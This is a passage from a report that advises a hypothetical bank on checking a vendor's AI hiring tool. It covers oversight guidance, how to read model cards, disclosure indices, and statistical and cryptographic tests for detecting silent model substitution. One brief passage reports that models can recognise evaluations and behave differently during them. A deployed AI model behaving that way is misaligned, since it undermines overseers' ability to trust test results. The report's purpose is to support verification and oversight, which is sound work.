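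The agency's third reason is also weaker than it looks. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of these tools fall outside Food and Drug Administration review, which leaves the discrimination rule as the only federal protection that covers them. That rule binds hospitals and other care providers, so a hospital must still look for discrimination in its tools, but it will have to rely on its contract to get the vendor's records.

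Even a complete label would have left out important facts. Nonalgorithmic contrasts HTI-5 with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In the pilot's first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors for problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest.

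The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The AI was not necessarily wrong each time, since a cautious system might be designed to pass doubtful cases to a person. But a hospital or a bank would want to know such a figure before deciding how many reviewers it needs, and it comes from records of the system in use, so a developer could not provide it at the start.

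### US guidance on the models that banks buy

Banks have long checked models they did not build, such as the credit scores they buy from other companies. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance telling banks to obtain evidence from the vendor about a model's design and intended use, along with test results and a clear statement of its limitations. Banks also had to validate their own use of the product. If the vendor kept its code secret, banks were to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the outputs changed, and on comparing the results with those of other models.

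This guidance bound banks rather than vendors, but it helped banks get documents because they could tell reluctant vendors that bank regulators expected to see them.

In April 2026 the same two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance. OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change, and the Federal Reserve's version is called SR 26-2. The new guidance still covers vendor products and their validation. It divides validation into two main parts, assessing whether the model's design makes sense for its purpose and comparing its outputs with what happened. A bank can do much of the comparison with its own records, but it needs information from the vendor to assess the design.

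The largest change is in how binding the guidance is. The OCC states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank that skips validating a vendor's model may still suffer if the model fails, but its examiners will not fault it simply for departing from the guidance. The bank also loses some leverage over vendors.

The new guidance is also narrower. It covers only quantitative methods that are "complex", a word the 2011 definition did not contain, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They also emphasise that a practice that suits one bank may not suit another, which gives a bank more freedom to decide how thoroughly to check a product.

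The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". If the hypothetical bank were American, the guidance would not cover its CV-screening product, which the vendor built on a large language model. It might cover an older product that scored CVs with a conventional statistical formula, so the bank could have official advice on validating only the tool that is easier to understand.

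The agencies said in April that they planned to request information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request only collects comments, so it would not by itself give a bank a right to a vendor's documents. A bank can still follow the guidance for a language model, and the 2011 advice on code that vendors keep secret suits a closed model fairly well.

### The US government as a buyer

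Federal agencies can ask for more than private deployers usually receive. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, directs agencies to obtain the following from the seller when they buy large language models: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report outputs that cause concern.

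The memorandum is meant to ensure that models are truthful and politically neutral, so the documents may contain little about hiring. A private bank can't invoke the memorandum, but it can ask for the same four items, and a vendor that sells to the government should already have them.

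## Reading model cards and other vendor documents

When the hypothetical bank asks its vendor for documents, it may get a two-page summary or a book-length report. Most of the documents will be model cards, datasheets or system cards, which cover different facts.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short, standard record to accompany a trained model. It gives the model's version, its intended and excluded uses, its test results, the data and measures behind those results, and its known limits. The researchers wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people.

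A datasheet records a dataset's purpose and contents, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, which uses it suits and who maintains it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics manufacturers, who supply a sheet of operating characteristics with each component. The bank is unlikely to see a full datasheet for a commercial language model, because developers guard their training data closely.

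A system card describes a released service, including its safeguards and safety tests, and often gives the developer's reasons for thinking the service safe enough to release. Meta used the name in 2022 for its explanation of how Instagram ranks posts, and later cards for language models followed the example of OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4. The "system" is normally the developer's own service, such as a chatbot, so if the bank's vendor sends a system card for the underlying language model, that card will not cover the CV-screening product.

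### Reading with a list in hand

Few deployers have time to read these documents in full. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, or about two hours of reading each. The bank will do better to search the document for each fact on its own list.

When a deploying organisation finds a relevant passage, it needs to separate measured results, which give a number and the test that produced it, from assertions, which may be just as true but give the reader nothing to check. In a document for developers who use its moderation model, OpenAI says it trained the model, like its others, on "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and staff. That description would fit almost any commercial model.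 The same passage also gives the model's exact version, which is far more useful to a deployer.

A result means little without its test conditions. The reader should look for the model version, the number of test cases, the instructions and tools the model had, and how many attempts it made at each case. For example, if a vendor reports 95% accuracy because its product judged 38 of 40 CVs correctly, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%.

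The reader then has to compare the tested use with its own. The bank would learn little about Polish CVs for branch staff from a test on English CVs for software jobs. The stated intended use is sometimes enough to raise a doubt. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has a card for a filter that identifies sexual and other unsuitable images. It quotes the developers of the underlying model, who wrote that their main intended users were AI researchers. A company filtering its customers' uploads would be using the model for something quite different.

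The last task is to list what is missing. The image filter's card marks some gaps with "More information needed", beside the licence and under further uses. Other gaps are harder to spot. The card has a section on bias, but that section opens with a general sentence about research on language models, although the filter classifies images. A reader who checked only whether the section existed would count bias as covered.

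### Four grades of evidence

It helps to record each claim along with how well it is supported. The four grades of support below are this report's own, not an industry standard. The examples from the bank's vendor are invented.

| Grade | What supports the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The company's word | The vendor states that its scoring is fair to all applicants |
| Reported with its method | A result, with enough detail for an outsider to judge the test | The vendor reports that its scores matched recruiters' ratings for 91% of 2,000 English CVs for software jobs, and describes the test |
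| Confirmed by an independent party | A result from someone with no stake in it | A university team ran paired CVs through last year's version and published what it found |
| Confirmed by the deployer | The deployer's own test or inspection | The bank runs its own past CVs through the product |

Each claim has its own grade, so one document can contain claims of several grades. A grade reflects how well a claim is supported, not how relevant it is. The university's test in the table has a higher grade than the vendor's, but the vendor's may be more useful if the product has changed a lot since last year. Before treating a tester as independent, the bank should ask who paid for the test, who chose the test cases and who could have stopped publication.

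Some claims can never reach the top grade, such as a developer's statement about where it got its training data.

In its April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator, OpenAI makes three claims about safeguards. It says that a monitor checks all the text and images a user enters and blocks any request that violates its policy. It also says that the monitor checks each finished image before the user sees it, and that new training has improved the classifier, the model that detects violations. As worded, all three claims are asserted.

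The two claims about the monitor are probably true, since a company would take a considerable risk by inventing a safeguard. But a deployer can't learn from them how often the monitor fails. It could get some evidence of this by submitting requests that break the policy and counting how many get through. It could not establish that the monitor checks every input, or that a refusal came from the monitor rather than from the image model.

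A deployer cannot test the claim that the classifier improved, because it would need the old classifier for comparison. To support the claim, OpenAI would have to publish results from before and after the training. Its card for the later ChatGPT Images 2.5 also lists the same improvement as recent, in identical words, so a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether the classifier changed between the two releases.

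### How much developers disclose

University researchers regularly compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much developers tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each fact that a company disclosed adequately. Of the indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Seven companies wrote reports on their own disclosures, and the researchers compiled them for the other six. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then respond.

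The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure the model's abilities. Nearly every benchmark score in a model card is therefore somewhat doubtful, because the model may be reproducing answers from its training data. The bank can avoid this problem by testing with CVs that have never been public.

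The fall from 58 to 41 is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks. In the 2025 edition, 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. The researchers also made several indicators stricter, so that, for example, a company no longer gets a point for a vague description of what its model can do. They also scored four companies for the first time, which got between 14 and 32 points. Without those four, the average would have been about 49.

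There is better evidence that some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It covers models such as Claude 4 and o3, which newer models have overtaken, so it is a better guide to a developer's habits than to the model a deployer would buy today. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the 13 reports, where a deployer can look up individual answers. These are more useful than the total score, which does not measure risk. The bank would want to know whether a developer publishes a change log, how long it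 keeps data and which uses it prohibits. It does not need the points for water consumption or an organisation chart.

The researchers' work also shows how easy it is to record a fact as missing when it isn't. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers searched public documents and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found information the researchers had overlooked for 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found for eight. It was better at collecting scattered facts about how companies distribute and monitor their models than at finding details deep in technical documents. It also returned some irrelevant material, which took expertise to weed out.

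After all 13 companies saw their draft scores and replied, the average rose by almost ten points. So the bank can reasonably use an AI agent to search a long model card, as long as someone checks what it finds. The bank should also ask the vendor about a missing fact before recording a transparency gap.

### A German study of 39 models

*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers at Bundesdruckerei, a German state-owned technology company, who wanted to help public bodies choose language models. Between March and May 2026, they searched developers' websites, model cards and technical papers for answers to 21 questions about each of 39 models from 13 developers. They took the questions from the EU's Code of Practice and its Model Documentation Form. A clear and verifiable answer earned two points and a partial one earned one,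 so a model could score at most 42.

Scores ranged from 18 to 38. Developers usually documented what the model was, how it was built and how to access it. They disclosed least about computing power and energy, where models earned an average of 11.5% of the available points. For 33 of the 39 models, the developer gave no figure for the energy used in training. Developers also disclosed little about safeguards for training data and what they had done to reduce bias. The missing information about bias would matter to the bank's assessment, though the missing energy figures hardly would.

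Developers that had signed the Code scored only slightly higher than the others, mainly on subjects such as intended use. This does not show that the Code has failed, because signatories promise to give much of the information to vendors and the authorities rather than to the public. A vendor may therefore have answers that Dalerci and colleagues could not find.

The scores are somewhat uncertain. One researcher did most of the manual scoring, and an automated agent then scored the same sources. They disagreed on 27.4% of the answers at first, and on 16.2% after the researchers corrected scores and wrote clearer rules. Dalerci and colleagues treat the lower figure as a measure of consistency, not accuracy. If the bank asks two colleagues whether a card answers its questions, they will probably disagree fairly often.

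Public documents are also patchy on what happens after release. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents and web pages to assess 13 organisations. It found more public information than ever on how people use AI and on possible effects on jobs, but little on how often harms and serious incidents occur. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, such as those for fairness and privacy.

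### Limits that fuller cards would not remove

A developer could answer all these questions and still give a misleading impression, because it chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Suppose it ran ten fairness tests and published only the six with good results. Every figure in its card would be correct, but a reader would think the model fairer than it is. A buyer can ask for a list of all the tests the developer ran, but would have to trust the answer.

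Developers also differ in what they report and how much. Campsie and colleagues found that some of the 22 cards they studied concentrated on abilities and others on safety or the decision to release, and that some contained dozens of numerical results while others had only a handful. A test that only one developer uses isn't necessarily bad, since older tests may miss the risks that developer cares about, but a buyer can't use it to compare models from different developers.

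Even when two cards report the same benchmark, the scores may not be comparable. Developers may use different versions of the benchmark, run only some of its tasks, give the model different tools, or let it reason for longer. The best models also now all score highly on many older benchmarks, so a small difference between two high scores may mean nothing. The bank could give both models the same CVs and compare the results, and should not choose between them using the scores on their cards.

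Campsie and colleagues also point out that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently because of it. A careful description of the test does not solve this problem. Anthropic has reported this behaviour in its own models and acknowledged that it reduces confidence in the results.

Most importantly for the bank, even the most complete model card would leave out the vendor's system prompt, the software that extracts text from CVs and the formula that produces the score. The card's results are also relevant only if the vendor is using the model it documents. The vendor could write a card for the whole product, but would still not know the bank's applicants or where the bank will set its cut-off.

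### A card for a child-safety classifier

Model cards can still be useful despite these limits. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, with a model card. Online platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but this method cannot recognise an image that nobody has reported before. A classifier estimates whether a new image shows abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms had relied on a few such classifiers whose makers disclosed very little about how well they worked. They argue that OpenAI's card gives users, for the first time, the information they need to use such a system as effectively as possible.

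Much of its value comes from detailed figures on precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that really show abuse, and recall is the share of abusive images that the classifier flags. A platform sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every image that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more abuse but usually sends more innocent images to human reviewers. With figures for this trade-off, a platform can choose a threshold that suits the number of reviewers it has.

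A deploying organisation cannot simply copy a precision figure from the classifier's model card, because precision also depends on how common abusive images are among its uploads. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others (both figures are invented). If one upload in 1,000 is abusive, about 44% of the flagged images will show abuse. If one in 10,000 is abusive, only about 7% will. The card (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections on interpreting precision, intended uses, known limitations and how to fit the classifier into a wider safety system.

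The card also discloses a result that OpenAI had reason to withhold. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

A platform that knows this could lower its threshold and hire more reviewers, or rely more on other evidence, such as user reports. Choosing a rival product because of the gap would be a mistake, since other makers have published no comparable results and theirs may be worse. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the figures but expect it to investigate the cause and show improvement.

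OpenAI's claims about this classifier have better support than those about its image generator. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the previous tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. The estimate comes from OpenAI's own evaluation, so it counts as reported with its method. OpenAI also stated that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, but this follows from the first result and is not separate evidence. If the classifier finds the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be correct.

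Some figures came from other companies. Reviewers at fal, which runs image-generating models for its customers, confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse images. This comes close to independent confirmation, but fal was an early partner and OpenAI announced the result. The figure also covers only high-confidence flags, so it doesn't measure how many abuse images the classifier missed. Another partner, invideo AI, reported that one flagged case in four led it to ban a user. The two figures are compatible because fal counted confirmed abuse images and invideo AI counted cases that led to bans.

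The outside praise for the card also comes partly from interested parties. Mitchell, who wrote the article with four others, led the original proposal for model cards. Two of the others, Camille François and Juliet Shen, have worked at ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI connected the classifier to ROOST's review tool at launch. But the article's main argument does not depend on trusting them, since anyone can see how a platform would use the figures on thresholds and missed images.

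The card is unusually helpful partly because the classifier has only one job, so OpenAI could test it on something close to what its users will do. A general-purpose language model has far too many uses for its developer to test each one this closely. The classifier's users also have little else to rely on, because possessing these images is a crime in most of the world, which makes it very hard for a platform to assemble its own test set. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of such material.

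The bank's vendor, though, sells a product with one main use, so the bank could ask it for the share of qualified applicants who score below each possible cut-off. It could also ask for the same figures by ethnicity and gender, and a description of the CVs used to calculate them. The answers would help the bank decide which cut-offs and groups to examine most closely in its own test. If the vendor has no such figures, it probably has not measured how often its product rejects qualified applicants.

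## Checking that the model served is the model documented

The system that scores the bank's applicants may be running a year after the developer wrote its model card, on another company's machines and under instructions the developer never saw. The card's results apply to that system only if there is a chain of custody, a checkable link between the model the developer evaluated and the model that answers the bank's requests. A deployer can rarely verify the whole link, but it can find out which version the vendor claims to use and test whether the product's behaviour has changed.

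### How an accurate document stops applying

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a name that the developer can point to different snapshots over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An alias saves a vendor the work of upgrading, but if the bank's vendor uses one, the bank's test results could go out of date without the vendor changing anything.

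A hosting company may also compress the model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which is called quantization. This saves memory and money but slightly alters the answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall studied, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it runs each model.

The software around the model can change as well. In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, and users complained about its quality for six weeks. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the underlying model never changed. One of the changes was an instruction in the system prompt to make answers shorter. Anthropic found that this instruction hurt code quality and withdrew it after four days.

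Anthropic says that at first the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. If the company that built both the model and the product had this much trouble, a bank with a few hundred test CVs should expect to miss some changes.

The same model can also behave differently depending on who sells it. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Some vendors buy access through a gateway, a company that offers many developers' models through one connection. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out that the model that answers through a gateway is not necessarily the one the customer requested.

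The worst cases involve unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that charged the official GPT-5 price for answers with the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. The bank should therefore ask whether its vendor buys directly from the developer.

### What developers let outsiders check

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that affects a deployed system's behaviour but that the company does not disclose with a named version and date. To measure how well outsiders could follow such changes, they scored nine developers on 29 questions about matters such as versions, change logs, retirement of old models and safety tests. They asked four more questions about the hosts. The developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

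The individual answers are more useful to a deployer than the totals.

| What the developer does | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes release notes or a change log | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
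| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider link a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |
| Has terms that leave outsiders free to benchmark its models | 3 |

GPT-5 is well documented but still fails this test. OpenAI's forty-page system card gives safety results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names of product lines that can change over time. Customers connect to dated snapshots, and the card does not state which of them produced the results. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the card and a snapshot's response whether the published results apply to that snapshot.

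Anthropic came closest to fully linking its published results to the model it released. It stated that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but for some dangerous abilities it reported the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but it means some figures do not describe the model on sale.

The zero in the table reflects a demanding standard, since Abraham and Bucknall required a public way to verify which model produced a response. Responses usually include the model's name, but only as the company's own statement. The result is not evidence that developers lie about which model they serve, and the bank has more reason to worry about changes that nobody thought worth announcing. Eight developers had a change log, but most used it for new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper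 gives both numbers) described changes in the behaviour of existing models.

Six of the nine developers lost the point for restrictive terms, but only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. The other five restrict the use of their models to build competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. These clauses probably would not stop a bank from testing a recruitment tool for its own use, because the bank is not a competitor. The bank should still get the vendor's written permission to run tests and keep the results.

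One person scored all the companies. The second author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. The study covers only what outsiders can see, so a developer with perfect internal records could still score zero. The researchers consulted many of the documents in May 2026, and newer system cards may name snapshots more precisely.

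### A routine for noticing changes

A deployer can do a good deal without a full chain of custody, and should start by pinning a snapshot. The hypothetical bank has no direct access to the model, so its contract should require the vendor to use a named snapshot and to give notice before moving to another. The version will still change eventually, because developers retire old models. The vendor can also change the prompt and filters unless the contract covers them.

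The bank should then record which version produced each score by logging the model identifier returned with the response, the product and prompt versions, the host and the settings. These are still the companies' own statements, but checking for a changed identifier takes little effort and gives early warning of a possible change to the model.

Asking a model what it is would be a poor way to check which model is being served. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models generally gave only their family and developer. They gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time, and an instruction in the system prompt could make a model identify itself as another company's.

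Next, the bank needs a fixed set of test cases that resemble its real work, such as invented CVs paired with its own job adverts. It should keep them private, because a company could recognise a well-known public test and treat it differently. It should run the set twice at the start, with the same settings, to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

Some variation is normal even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services at this setting and compared the answers with those from their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly. The likely causes are differences in software and in how graphics chips carry out calculations, so a single changed word is almost no evidence that the model served differs from the one documented.

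The bank then reruns the set on a schedule, before each large recruitment round, and after any change the vendor announces. Each time, it tests whether the answers differ by more than the normal variation.

### Testing for a change with 500 CVs

Suppose that on the day the bank approves the product, it runs 500 test CVs and records which of them pass its cut-off. (The figures here are invented.) It runs them again the next day, and 480 of the results (96%) match these reference answers. The other 20 probably belong to applicants near the cut-off. When the bank repeats the test three months later, only 450 (90%) match.

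To judge whether chance could explain the fall, the bank first averages the two rates, which gives 93%. The standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce, is

√(0.93 × 0.07 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

The measured gap is 6 points, or about 3.7 standard errors (z ≈ 3.7). If nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear about once in 5,000 comparisons.

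This calculation treats the two runs as independent, which is not quite right because they use the same CVs. A paired test uses only the CVs for which the model's answer matched the reference answer in one run but not the other. Depending on how many of the original 20 mismatches disappeared, the paired z would be between 3.6 and 5.5, so the conclusion holds across that range.

A bank that repeats the test every week should not react to every z above 2, since an unchanged product would set off two or three false alarms a year. A threshold of 3 would reduce that to about one every seven years, but the bank would usually miss a smaller change, such as a fall from 96% to 93%, which gives a z of only about 2.1. Using more test CVs would make such changes easier to detect.

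The bank now knows that the product behaves differently, but not whether the developer replaced the model, the vendor edited the prompt, or someone updated the software that extracts text from CVs. It also does not know whether the product got worse, because the reference answers are the product's earlier answers, which may have been wrong. The new mismatches might all involve borderline applicants, or mostly applicants with foreign qualifications. The bank should look at which CVs are affected, ask the vendor for an explanation, and repeat its checks of accuracy and bias before it relies on the scores again.

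### Comparing written answers

Counting matches works for a product that passes or rejects each CV. A model that writes text may word its answer differently every time, so a tester has to compare the whole range of its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with a two-sample test, which checks whether a set of answers from the service and a set from a trusted reference could plausibly come from the same model.

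The test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they contain the same token, which is a word or part of a word. It then combines the average counts into a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets will be about as similar as answers from the same set, so the result will be close to zero. In an invented example where answers match at an average of 12 positions within each set but only 9 between sets, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

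To see whether chance could produce a value that large, the tester pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

The test assumes that the tester sends the same mix of prompts to both sources with the same settings, that the answers are independent of each other, and that the reference is genuine. For a model with downloadable weights, the tester can run a copy as the reference. For a closed model, most customers can use only the service's own earlier answers. The test can then detect a change since the customer collected those answers, but it cannot show that the service was running the documented model at that time.

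In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected compressed models and watermarked models (whose text carries a hidden pattern so the company can recognise it later) 77.4% of the time at the median. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending no more than a dollar on each audit. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

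Some of the eleven were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been, which is hard to explain by rounding. But the 35% figure is more than two years old and covers only open-weight models. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that he did the work in his role at Stanford.

The assumption about settings is the weakest. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest companies also alter a model's answers through undocumented choices, such as default system prompts and penalties for repetition. A test may then raise a false alarm. *API-TAIL* proposes looking for individual answers that would be very unusual for the claimed model, because a harmless setting tends to shift all the answers together.

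### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Cai and colleagues found that tests based only on text are poor at detecting small changes. They trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of compressed versions, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. The MMD test also failed when only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model, so a service that switches models for some requests, perhaps at busy times, could easily go undetected.

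Some undetected changes matter little, though. A compressed version of one Llama model scored 77.8% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 78.2% for the original. That benchmark does not measure how the model handles CVs, so the bank would still want to know whether compression affects this.

A service that reveals output probabilities gives testers much more information. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent a single letter, "x", and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. They averaged the logarithm of each probability across the repeated requests and used random splits to test whether the averages had changed.

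They compared methods on 290 slightly altered models using AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a comparison with an altered model than to one with an unaltered model. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Their method had an AUC of 0.915, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at the price of GPT-4.1. The MMD test had an AUC of 0.670 and would cost $146 a year for the same checks. It did much worse here than in its own paper because many of the alterations were deliberately tiny.

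The method works only where a service returns probabilities, and just 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. At a temperature of zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but for a few, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely, and repeated requests return a mix of both. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and requests then return only one of the two.

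The researchers proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes increasingly easy to detect with a tied prompt but almost impossible to detect with an ordinary one. To find tied prompts, they sent random short inputs three times each and kept those that produced different answers. They then recorded 50 answers to each of five tied prompts. Each later check used only three answers per prompt.

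Three answers to one prompt would not be enough. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will match a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½), and the tie will appear to have broken. The chance of this happening with all five prompts at once is about one in 1,000. A tester who checks every hour would still see it about nine times a year, so it makes sense to wait and see whether a change persists. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best rival that used only text reached 0.88 for $67.

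Both methods found changes in live services. The 2025 study followed 189 of them over more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 services run by OpenAI. The researchers asked some of the companies to explain, but two declined to share details and two did not reply. In the 2026 study, 8 of 53 services changed within 23 days. One of these changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger one. The other suspected changes have no such confirmation.

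The hypothetical bank could not use either method itself, because its vendor's product only accepts CVs and returns scores. The vendor could run either one for a few dollars a year, and the bank could ask it to do so and report any alarms. The tests are so sensitive that new hardware may trigger an alarm, as well as a new model. After an alarm, the bank should therefore rerun its own test CVs before doing anything else.

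Researchers continue to extend these methods. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* estimates what share of a gateway's traffic goes to a substitute. *AgentProv* (2026) covers models that act as agents, and identifies them by the tools they choose in set situations. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models its developers tested, but it would not help with a product that only reads CVs and so doesn't choose tools.

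### Stronger proof

A statistical test can show that two sets of answers differ, but it cannot prove that they came from the same model. Three other techniques offer stronger evidence that the model is the same, but each requires the deployer to take something on trust.

A content hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one bit almost certainly changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. Replicate, one of the hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's study, identifies every deployed model by a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that the served model is the one the evaluator tested. This seems slightly too strong, because a remote customer still has to trust Replicate to run the file the hash identifies. A deployer that downloads the weights and runs them itself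 can check the hash directly.

Hardware attestation deals with that problem. The host runs the model inside a protected area of a chip that even the host's own staff cannot alter unnoticed. The chip calculates hashes of what the host has loaded and signs them with a key from the manufacturer. The customer then compares the signed hashes with the published ones. As Cai and colleagues explain, customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host's honesty. They also need someone to publish the correct hashes for the weights and the software, and the software must be open to outside inspection.

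This protection slows a model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. The protection reduced the amount of text the chip produced by about 15% when it handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service operates.

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, which would suit a closed model. However, producing the proof takes a lot of computation. According to the 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues, a 2024 system called zkLLM took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.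 The computation needed may have fallen since, but the most capable commercial models are probably far larger.

Companies willing to cooperate can use methods that need less computation. *TOPLOC* (2025) greatly reduces the computation by using a compact record of the model's internal activity. *DiFR* (2025) uses the random seed, the number that determines how a model picks among likely words. A tester who knows the seed and has a trusted copy of the model can check particular answers, not just their overall pattern.

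| Technique | What it proves | What the deployer must still trust | Cost | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | Two files are identical | The host, unless the deployer runs the model itself | Almost nothing | Any model with downloadable weights; one of the seven hosts studied uses hashes to identify deployments |
| Hardware attestation | A protected chip loaded particular weights and software | The chip's manufacturer and whoever publishes the correct hashes | Under 3% of output on a busy service, in a 2025 test of a small model | Suitable chips are on sale, but none of the nine developers studied offers customers a public way to verify the served model |
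| Cryptographic proof | Particular weights produced a particular answer | The mathematics, and the developer's statement that it evaluated those weights | Several minutes per proof for a mid-sized model in 2024 | Research systems; again, none of the nine developers offers public verification |

The bank is therefore unlikely at present to get proof that a closed model is the one documented. Its vendor could offer a contractual promise to use one snapshot, logs that name the snapshot, and an alert when the model's behaviour changes. For a product that ranks job applicants, this is probably enough, provided the bank also reruns its own test CVs. Stronger proof is easier to justify where someone might profit from secretly substituting a model, as with a cheap reseller.

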